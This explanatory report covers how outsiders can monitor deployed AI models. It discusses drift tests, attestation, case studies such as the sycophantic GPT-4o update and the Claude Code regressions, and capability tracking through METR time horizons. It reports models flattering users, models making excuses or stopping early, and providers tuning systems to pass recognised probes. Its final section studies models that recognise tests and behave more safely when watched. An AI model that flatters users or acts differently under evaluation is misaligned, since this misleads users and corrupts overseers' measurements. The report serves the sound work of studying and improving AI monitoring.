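None of these tests can identify the cause of a change. In December 2025 the system from Leshin and colleagues correctly detected a shift in the answers from an endpoint run by the hosting company Parasail, although nobody had altered the model. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware supplier.

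An alarm also doesn't show which behaviour changed. A model that responds differently to the letter "x" could have become much less safe, or it could have changed in ways no user would notice. In one of the 37 field cases, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest using log probability tracking as a cheap first alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. It might test refusals, accuracy or whatever else people care about. But the investigation works only if the monitor has already asked the old version the same questions, because the provider may have withdrawn that version by the time of the alarm.

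A model can also change without triggering an alarm. A new filter that blocks only questions about chemistry would not affect the response to the prompt "x". A change that makes long answers shorter may not alter the first token. Someone who queries an endpoint directly will miss changes to the product layer of a company's chat app. A provider could also tune a system to pass probes it recognises.

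The cheapest methods are least well tested on models that reason at length before they answer. Some providers hide this reasoning, so an outsider can't see the first token the model produced. Bruckner excluded models that always reason this way, and B3IT could not run on two Amazon endpoints for the same reason. Providers can also restrict access without warning. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there impossible.

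### Evidence from inside the provider

*Attestation* would let an outsider check the system itself. The provider runs the model in a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator can't read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result, and anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. The measurement is a *hash*, a short code calculated from an entire file, so changing any part of the file changes the code. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that also hashes the model's weights, so that a regulator could check which model produced an answer.

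Unlike outside tests, attestation can expose a change that doesn't affect the answers to any of the test questions. A provider also can't hide a new configuration from it by making the new answers resemble the old ones. But attestation covers only what the provider includes. If the hash covers the weights and not the system prompt, attestation won't reveal a change to the prompt.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from running a model this way at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Ristea and Mavroudis still consider cost the main obstacle, because providers would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a system for managing the signing keys. Outsiders can't do this without the provider's cooperation.

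A matching hash also doesn't show whether a model is safe. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that, for secret software, it confirms only that "something with this digest is running". Imamura proposes running the safety checks inside protected hardware too, and signing the results together with the hash of whatever was checked. In the prototype, a scanner inside the protected hardware checked a Python script for security flaws, rather than an AI model. A developer could also run many checks and publish only the favourable results, so Imamura advises customers to specify which checks they require.

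Attestation also requires trust in the chip manufacturer. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to remove this requirement with a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. An ordinary computer can check the proof in about ten milliseconds, but producing one took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. To save work, the system checks a random sample of the calculation. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.

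As a simpler step, providers could now identify each version of a model by a hash of its contents and keep old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate does this. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they ask for, so this would not stop a dishonest company from running a different one. It would help with the routine updates that Ristea and Mavroudis regard as the ordinary case, because a changed model would get a new hash.

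## When deployed AI systems changed behaviour, who noticed first?

Daily users of an AI system have usually been the first to notice when it changed, but they have often been wrong about the cause. In the spring of 2023, many regular ChatGPT users became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. OpenAI denied making it worse to save money. That summer, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) reported measurements in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that seemed to prove the users right, but a dispute over one of the tasks showed how easily such measurements can mislead.

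### The prime number dispute

OpenAI was offering programmers March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, so the researchers could put the same questions to each. In one task, the models were told to reason step by step and say whether a number such as 17,077 was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average answer also shrank from 638 characters to about 4, because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason and answered only yes or no.

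Those figures come from a revised version of the study. In the original, all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, this switch looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

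They concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study contained no evidence of lost capability. In their account, a model gets its abilities from a long initial training that is too expensive to repeat. Cheaper training, which companies regularly add afterwards, can bring out an ability or suppress it. They made a similar point about a programming task, where the June version had started adding text around its code. The study's researchers counted this as a failure because the answer would no longer run as it stood, even if the code was correct.

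Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4 still did much worse in June than in March. But whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites with no factor below 30, Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March version. The March version may have done more than check last digits, since the researchers examined eight of its answers by hand and found the reasoning mostly sound. But its score doesn't show whether it could tell primes from composites. The June score doesn't either, because a model that calls 99.7% of numbers composite will get about half of them right whatever its ability.

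James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Users still had good reason to complain. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that telling people the model still has an ability is little help when their prompts have stopped working.

### A near-daily record of the 2024 election

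Comparing two versions shows that something changed between them, but not when. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models, most of them every day, from 23 July to 12 November 2024. These came from 573 original questions, each asked in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front.

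The researchers divided their questions into three groups so that they could narrow down the cause of a change:

- The answers to 158 questions should have stayed constant, such as the date of the election. If they changed, the model had probably changed.
- The answers to 415 questions could reasonably change with the campaign, such as which candidate voters trusted on the economy.
- A further 32 control questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and medicine. A change in these answers would suggest an update to the whole system, since new safeguards for election questions should leave them alone.

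Eight of the models had no internet access, so news could not affect their answers, even those about the campaign. The researchers also set randomness to zero. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured how far it was from that model's average answer to the same question.

The record contained gradual drifts and three sudden jumps. The jump on 2 October affected only GPT-4o and happened because OpenAI had just switched that name from the model's May version to its August version. This showed that the method could detect a real update. Nobody has explained the other two jumps. On 3 September, the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed together, mostly in predictions and exit polls, while those of Google's Gemini did not. Around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to answer questions about the campaign differently, but its answers to the constant questions showed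 no such jump.

These changes were mild but persistent. On 23 September, for example, Claude wrote that its forecast for Kamala Harris reflected "a net unfavorable rating". The next day it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception".

The researchers suggest that companies may have adjusted their safeguards in response to events. That could explain why two rivals' models changed on the same day, but so could a change in the researchers' own software. The Perplexity model in the study also moved to a new version on 3 September, so somebody may have been editing the set-up. The set-up did cause some false signals. To save money, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens, and a mid-October jump in a version of GPT-4o with web search may have come from an increase in unfinished answers.

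A model with downloadable weights, running unchanged on the researchers' own computer, would have helped to separate these explanations. It would have served the same purpose as the target gases at Mauna Loa. If the model's answers had jumped too, the fault would have been in the measurement.

The study cost about $33,500, plus credits from OpenAI and Google. It appeared in September 2025, more than ten months after the election, so it could not warn anyone at the time. But the researchers published all the answers, which nobody could have collected afterwards.

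### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release but had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

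Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a release, and it decided to trust the positive results.

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on users' ratings, and the training had just pushed the model towards answers that users rate highly. The two ozone instruments on Nimbus-7 had a similar problem, because both depended on the same standard profiles.

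OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from feedback and internal data that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Expert testers had noticed first, but OpenAI acted only after the public had used the new version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up".

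This change was easier to catch than most will be, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and the fault was visible in the tone of ordinary conversation. A fault that appears only in long or unusual tasks could last much longer, as Anthropic's customers found a year later.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a tool from Anthropic that uses the company's Claude models to read, write and run code on a programmer's computer. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made three changes that harmed it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

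| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but somewhat weaker work |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its own tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change in a message inside the tool, and most of them kept the new default. Users soon began to complain. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but it had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback.

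The fault of 26 March was an accident. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the tool delete it again at every later turn. People also reported reaching their usage limits sooner, probably because the deletions stopped the tool from reusing stored text.

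The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

On 16 April Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions, and to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One test showed that the word limits lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, its leading models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April and published its full account on 23 April.

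Anthropic credited its users with making it possible to find and fix the problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame.

### What 6,852 session logs could show

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chip company AMD. She posted it on GitHub, a website for sharing code, on 2 April, according to VentureBeat. Ben Vanik, who worked with her on the analysis, had logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April, in which the model took 234,760 actions. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post, credits Vanik with the data analysis. He let Claude write the text, which he published as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

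| | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

This is much better evidence than a feeling that the tool had become careless. The software had recorded the sessions automatically, mostly before anyone planned to analyse them, and all the measures got worse together.

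However, the baseline was weak. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with about 15,000 in the last. Most of the January logs had been lost. Anthropic also launched Opus 4.6 in early February, so the earliest sessions must have used an older model. In early March, the user also went from running one to three sessions at a time to five to ten or more, across ten projects. Someone supervising ten sessions may well interrupt them for different reasons than someone supervising three.

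One of the analysis's most striking figures is less informative than it looks, because it comes from a script written in response to the behaviour it counts. The script, which caught the model making excuses or stopping early, went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. The earlier zero may mean only that the behaviour wasn't being counted yet.

The analysis attributed the problem to a reduction in the model's reasoning, and dated the decline to when Anthropic began hiding the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that hiding the text had no effect on the reasoning. He pointed instead to two changes in settings. Since 9 February the model had adjusted how long it thought, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort. He advised people who wanted more reasoning to raise the effort setting.

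The logs fit Cherny's account of the hidden text better than Vanik's. Vanik estimated that the typical length of the model's reasoning had fallen by about two-thirds in late February, before Anthropic hid any of it. The number of files the model read for each edit also fell, mostly in mid-February. The three faults Anthropic later admitted had not begun by then, so they can't explain that part of the decline. The February change to the model's reasoning might explain it, as might the new model or a change in the user's work.

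Cherny's explanation was incomplete too. When he replied, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning was already active, and a higher effort setting would not have fixed it. One clue was a complaint from Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who said he had set effort to the maximum and still got sloppy work that ignored his instructions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

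Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had secretly weakened the model to cope. They had some reason for suspicion, since the company had tightened usage limits at busy hours in late March to manage demand. Anthropic denied weakening the model, and no public evidence has shown that it did. Users could not infer the company's motives from the tool's behaviour. The developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", and that the software around the models was at fault.

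### Daily trackers and a false alarm

That spring, MarginLab, a company with no ties to the big AI developers, was already testing Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab started the tracker after Anthropic admitted in September 2025 to earlier faults. It ran the tasks in Claude Code itself, as a customer would.

The tracker's status on 6 April was "Nominal", according to StanAngeloff in the Hacker News forum discussion *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*. Two of the three faults were active that day. One day's status is limited evidence, but the tracker's design could have caused it to miss all three.

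Small drops take many runs to detect. MarginLab's results had to change by about 13.8 percentage points in one day, or 4.8 points over a week, to be statistically significant. In Anthropic's tests, the lower effort setting made results only slightly worse. The instruction to write less lasted four days, or about 200 runs, enough to detect a drop of perhaps six or seven points. If the 3% drop that Anthropic measured means three points, the tracker would have needed most of a month to detect it.

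More runs would not have caught the deletion bug, because it affected only sessions left idle for over an hour, and a benchmark that works through each task without a break would never trigger it. Users came across it because some of them took long breaks in the middle of a session. A monitor could catch such a fault by pausing a few tasks and resuming them later, but only if its designers think of that in advance.

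On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a different benchmark, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and had therefore been "nerfed", or deliberately weakened. The drop was poor evidence for this because, as the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out, the earlier score came from 6 tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks that both tests shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, VentureBeat reports, and one wrong answer could account for much of that. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had fixed the first two faults in Claude Code but had not yet introduced the third.

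### Where to measure

Anthropic's three changes affected Claude Code and two related products, which are software that sends requests to the company's models. They did not affect the API, which programmers use to query the models directly. Hourly checks of the API for shifts in log probabilities would have correctly found none all spring, because the models had not changed, but would have misled anyone who took the results as evidence about Claude Code.

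Monitoring only the product can show that the service got worse, but not whether the model or the surrounding software was responsible. It is best to give the same tasks to both the product and the model directly. If only the product's results get worse, the fault is probably in the surrounding software. If both get worse, it is more likely to be in the model or the computers that run it. NOAA uses the same reasoning when it fills one set of flasks with air from its analyser's intake line and another with air collected out on the lava.

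Products are harder to test than APIs. Cen and colleagues wanted to study chatbots, which is how most people use these models, but the companies limited how many questions one account could ask. The chatbots also adapted to past conversations, so the researchers would have needed new accounts every day to stop one day's questions from affecting the next day's answers. They used the API instead, with randomness set to zero and a request for answers under 100 words, though few voters would have used either setting.

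A product may also behave differently for different customers. In April 2026 programmers using Claude Code could raise the effort setting, while people with the cheaper Pro plan could not change it in Anthropic's desktop app. Anthropic's staff often used a different version from the public, and the company has since promised that more of them will use the public version. A monitor therefore has to record the software version, the subscription and the settings with every result, much as NOAA records which cylinder it used to calibrate each reading. Otherwise a change in the monitor's account could look like a change in the AI.

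## How can AI capability be tracked when tests are outgrown and models are withdrawn?

A fixed panel can show that a deployed model has become worse, but it is a poor record of how much the best models improve over several years. Keeling's first analyser could stay in use until 2006 because carbon dioxide never rose beyond the level it could measure. But AI models can go from failing almost every question on a test to answering most of them correctly within two years, and a test that every model passes can't show which is better.

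### Tests with a ceiling

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, shows how quickly models can outgrow a test. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best score they reported was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. By then, the test's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, had issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, and the testing company Artificial Analysis had measured 68% on it for Claude Opus 5.5.

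These numbers don't form a single record. Fable 5.2 had tools, which can raise a score without any change in the model. The 68% comes from a different model on a different set of questions, so we can't use it to tell whether the refined version is harder.

The real ceiling on a test score is often below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. If 10% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 90%. A model that scores 97% was probably exposed to the official answers.

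That can happen because published questions spread across the internet, where companies collect text to train new models. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's questions but has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will get that fifth right and half of the rest, scoring 60%. Nobody could distinguish this from a real improvement by the score alone. To reduce this risk, a monitor can keep its questions private, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, does with its private tasks. But it still has to send them to the company whose model it is testing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when it tests a model with public weights, it looks for a hosting company that will not retain the data.

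### Linking an old test to a new one

A monitor can replace an outgrown test without breaking the record if some models take both the old test and the new one, much as an overlap between two instruments shows the difference between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used such models to put many tests on one scale. Their formula is

score = *σ*(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*))

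*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the test's difficulty, in the same units. *α* is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function *σ* is the logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens near 0% and 100%. With a slope of 1, it gives these scores:

| Capability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

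Suppose a model scores 73% on an old test and 27% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. The model's capability is one unit above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's, so the new test is two units harder. If a later model scores 50% on the new test, its capability equals that test's difficulty and is two units above the old test's. Its expected score on the old test is therefore 88%, even if nobody ever gives it that test.

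One shared model is not enough in practice, because the slopes are unknown too. If the old test's slope were 2, a score of 73% would put the first model only half a unit above it. The gap between the tests would then be 1.5 units, and the later model's expected score on the old test would be 95%. Estimating slopes as well as difficulties requires scores on both tests from several models of different ability. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and excluded models with scores on three or fewer tests.

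On their scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The research organisation Epoch AI, where three of the five researchers work, uses the same approach for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

The scale is least reliable for the newest tests. When almost every model scores near zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the test's difficulty. A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

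The researchers also tested whether their scale could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed, so an alarm is only a reason to look further. In the real data, they found that the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. Epoch AI later reported a similar acceleration of 90%, and one of 40% in METR's series that October. Both series depend heavily on tasks with clear right answers, where progress may have sped up more than elsewhere, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration.

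### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's series measures capability in human working time. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how many hours a human expert would need, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which is usually less than a person would take. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

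To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people took one, two and four hours, the task would count as two hours long. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

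METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long people would take to do equivalent work in their own jobs, because its contractors start with no knowledge of the project. A horizon of two hours therefore describes what a new hire could do in two hours. The model's even chance of success at that length is also an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and it always solved a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest.

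By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because few tasks were hard enough to make the model fail. If a model still succeeds 60% of the time on the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond any METR has tested, and a small change in the curve moves that point a long way.

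According to METR (2026), the suite then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the resulting uncertainty was often a factor of two in each direction. The human times were weakest for the long tasks, which mattered most. Only five of the 31 long tasks had times from people who had done them, and the others relied on estimates. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

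In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), having added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgment. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

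Changing the tasks can alter the apparent rate of progress. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (METR, 2026). The estimate for the whole series, which starts in 2019, stayed at 196 days. METR could make this comparison because it had results from both suites.

METR also publishes its data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error in those times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Similarly, an error in the assumed lifetime of CFC-11 distorted the estimated level of emissions much more than the estimated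 change. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

AI time horizons can double at a steady rate even if some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

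The horizons are also a poor guide to how well a model will do an ordinary job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from Epoch's index with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those based on the companies' data. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave real work from its own office to six models, including the top two on its index, and none met the standard it expects of employees. These results don't contradict METR's, since its tasks are self-contained and most office work isn't, but they do mean that a one-week horizon shouldn't be read as the ability to replace an employee for a week.

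### Forecasts that missed the pace

Without a good record, people have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

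The largest forecasting error concerned an ability with almost no record to extrapolate from. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one such problem.

But Todd and other forecasters had years of scores for many of the things they got wrong. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. He also misread percentages, not fully appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is about as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the first is a gain of 0.71 units and the second 0.81, while going from 10%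 to 12% is a gain of only 0.20. His forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

Even a forecaster who used the right series could be too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extrapolated the time horizon trend and predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours, and Cotra thought the prediction much too conservative. Other forecasters were too optimistic, including Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They later raised that figure to 75%.

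### Measurements that only developers can make

One measure, *pretraining loss*, uses no test questions. It describes how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and lower is better. It is the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct next token. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could better understand and monitor their models.

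Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and some objections to using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns such things as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these examples, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

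| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anyone who watched only the loss would have missed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o1 and would have ranked GPT-4.5 first. Developers can also shift the loss by changing the training set-up or the format of the evaluation. A limit on loss might lead them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss with its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

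The available series give outsiders very different amounts of control:

| Series | Who runs it | What it needs from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Access to released models, or scores that others have published |
| Time horizons | METR | Access to released models, and special arrangements for unreleased ones |
| Pretraining loss | Each developer | Models and data from inside the company |
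| Effect of AI on research at Anthropic | METR, in October 2026 | Inside access, with Anthropic able to remove confidential material |

Outsiders run the first two, though Google DeepMind paid for the work by Ho and colleagues and employs two of the researchers. The last case shows that inside access can come with limits on publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could have helped other developers move faster. METR could say that material was missing, but readers could not check the reasoning.

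Anthropic also publishes some of its own measurements, such as how much of its AI research is done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. This monitoring would make the figures easier to trust if the evaluators are also allowed to report disagreements.

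### How a released model can gain ability

People can get better results from a model without changing its weights. They may write clearer instructions, let it reason for longer, or build a better *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. For example, a model that can run its own code can find mistakes it would otherwise have left in.

Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's success rate when software can check the answers. If a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The gain across a whole test would usually be smaller because a model always fails some tasks, as GPT-5 did with a third of those near its horizon.

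A test score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold, settings and budget. METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before it tests a model on the rest, and checks that the model had a large enough token budget. This gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but only with the scaffolds available at the time. If someone builds a much better scaffold a year later, the old result will understate what the model can now do. A safety assessment made at release can become outdated in the same way, even if the developer changes nothing.

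### Why old models are worth keeping

Rerunning an old model with new tools would separate progress due to better tools from progress due to better models. In a hypothetical example, a 2025 model scores 40% with 2025 tools and 55% with 2026 tools, while a 2026 model scores 75% with the 2026 tools. The tools account for 15 points of the increase and the new model for 20. Without the 55% result, people might credit all 35 points to the new model. The split is approximate because tools designed for a new model may work poorly with an old one.

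Evaluators can also use old models to detect leaked questions. Suppose a new model beats an old one by 30 points on questions that have been public for years, but by only 20 on fresh questions of the same kind. If the old model scores the same on both sets, and neither model scores close to the maximum on either, the extra 10 points suggest that the new model was exposed to some of the public questions or their answers.

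An unchanged old model can also serve as the fixed reference that the 2024 election study lacked.

Companies withdraw hosted models because keeping them available ties up computers that newer models could use. Once a model is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can give it a new test, so a monitor has to link old and new tests through the models that remain. Errors build up as more links are added. If each link is uncertain by 0.1 units and the errors are independent, a chain of four links is uncertain by 0.2 units, which is more than four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found.

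Models with downloadable weights are easiest to keep, because an outside monitor can store a copy and run it for as long as it has suitable computers. For closed models, the developer would have to keep the old version available, perhaps only to researchers and for a few weeks a year. The monitor should also save the scaffold, the settings and the complete answers. Even if the model is no longer available, the monitor can use those answers to correct a grading mistake years later, as NOAA did with its readings from Barrow.

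## What access, independence and funding would an outside monitor of AI need?

Nobody can stop NOAA from sampling the air over the Pacific, but an AI provider can close a monitor's account. The provider also owns the endpoint and can log every question it receives. Its model may behave differently when a question looks like a test, whereas the air has the same composition whether or not anyone measures it.

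### When models recognise a test

Language models have become good at telling tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models about 750 records and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, but the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

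A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think of it unprompted or act on it, and the evidence for changed behaviour is patchier. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, the model suspected a test, reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, and carried out the instruction anyway.

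A monitor also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished tests from real use in their internal calculations. The developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model says it is being tested during safety tests and during live traffic, but warns that when the model doesn't say so, this is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

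This could seriously distort a long record. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations, but only 4% of the time when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the monitor's questions, the monitor will measure

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8%

If its successor behaves identically but recognises four-fifths of the questions, the measured rate will be 5.2%. The record will show misbehaviour falling by two-fifths even though nothing has improved for users. Unlike a constant bias, this one grows as models improve, so it creates a false trend, as a drifting reference gas would.

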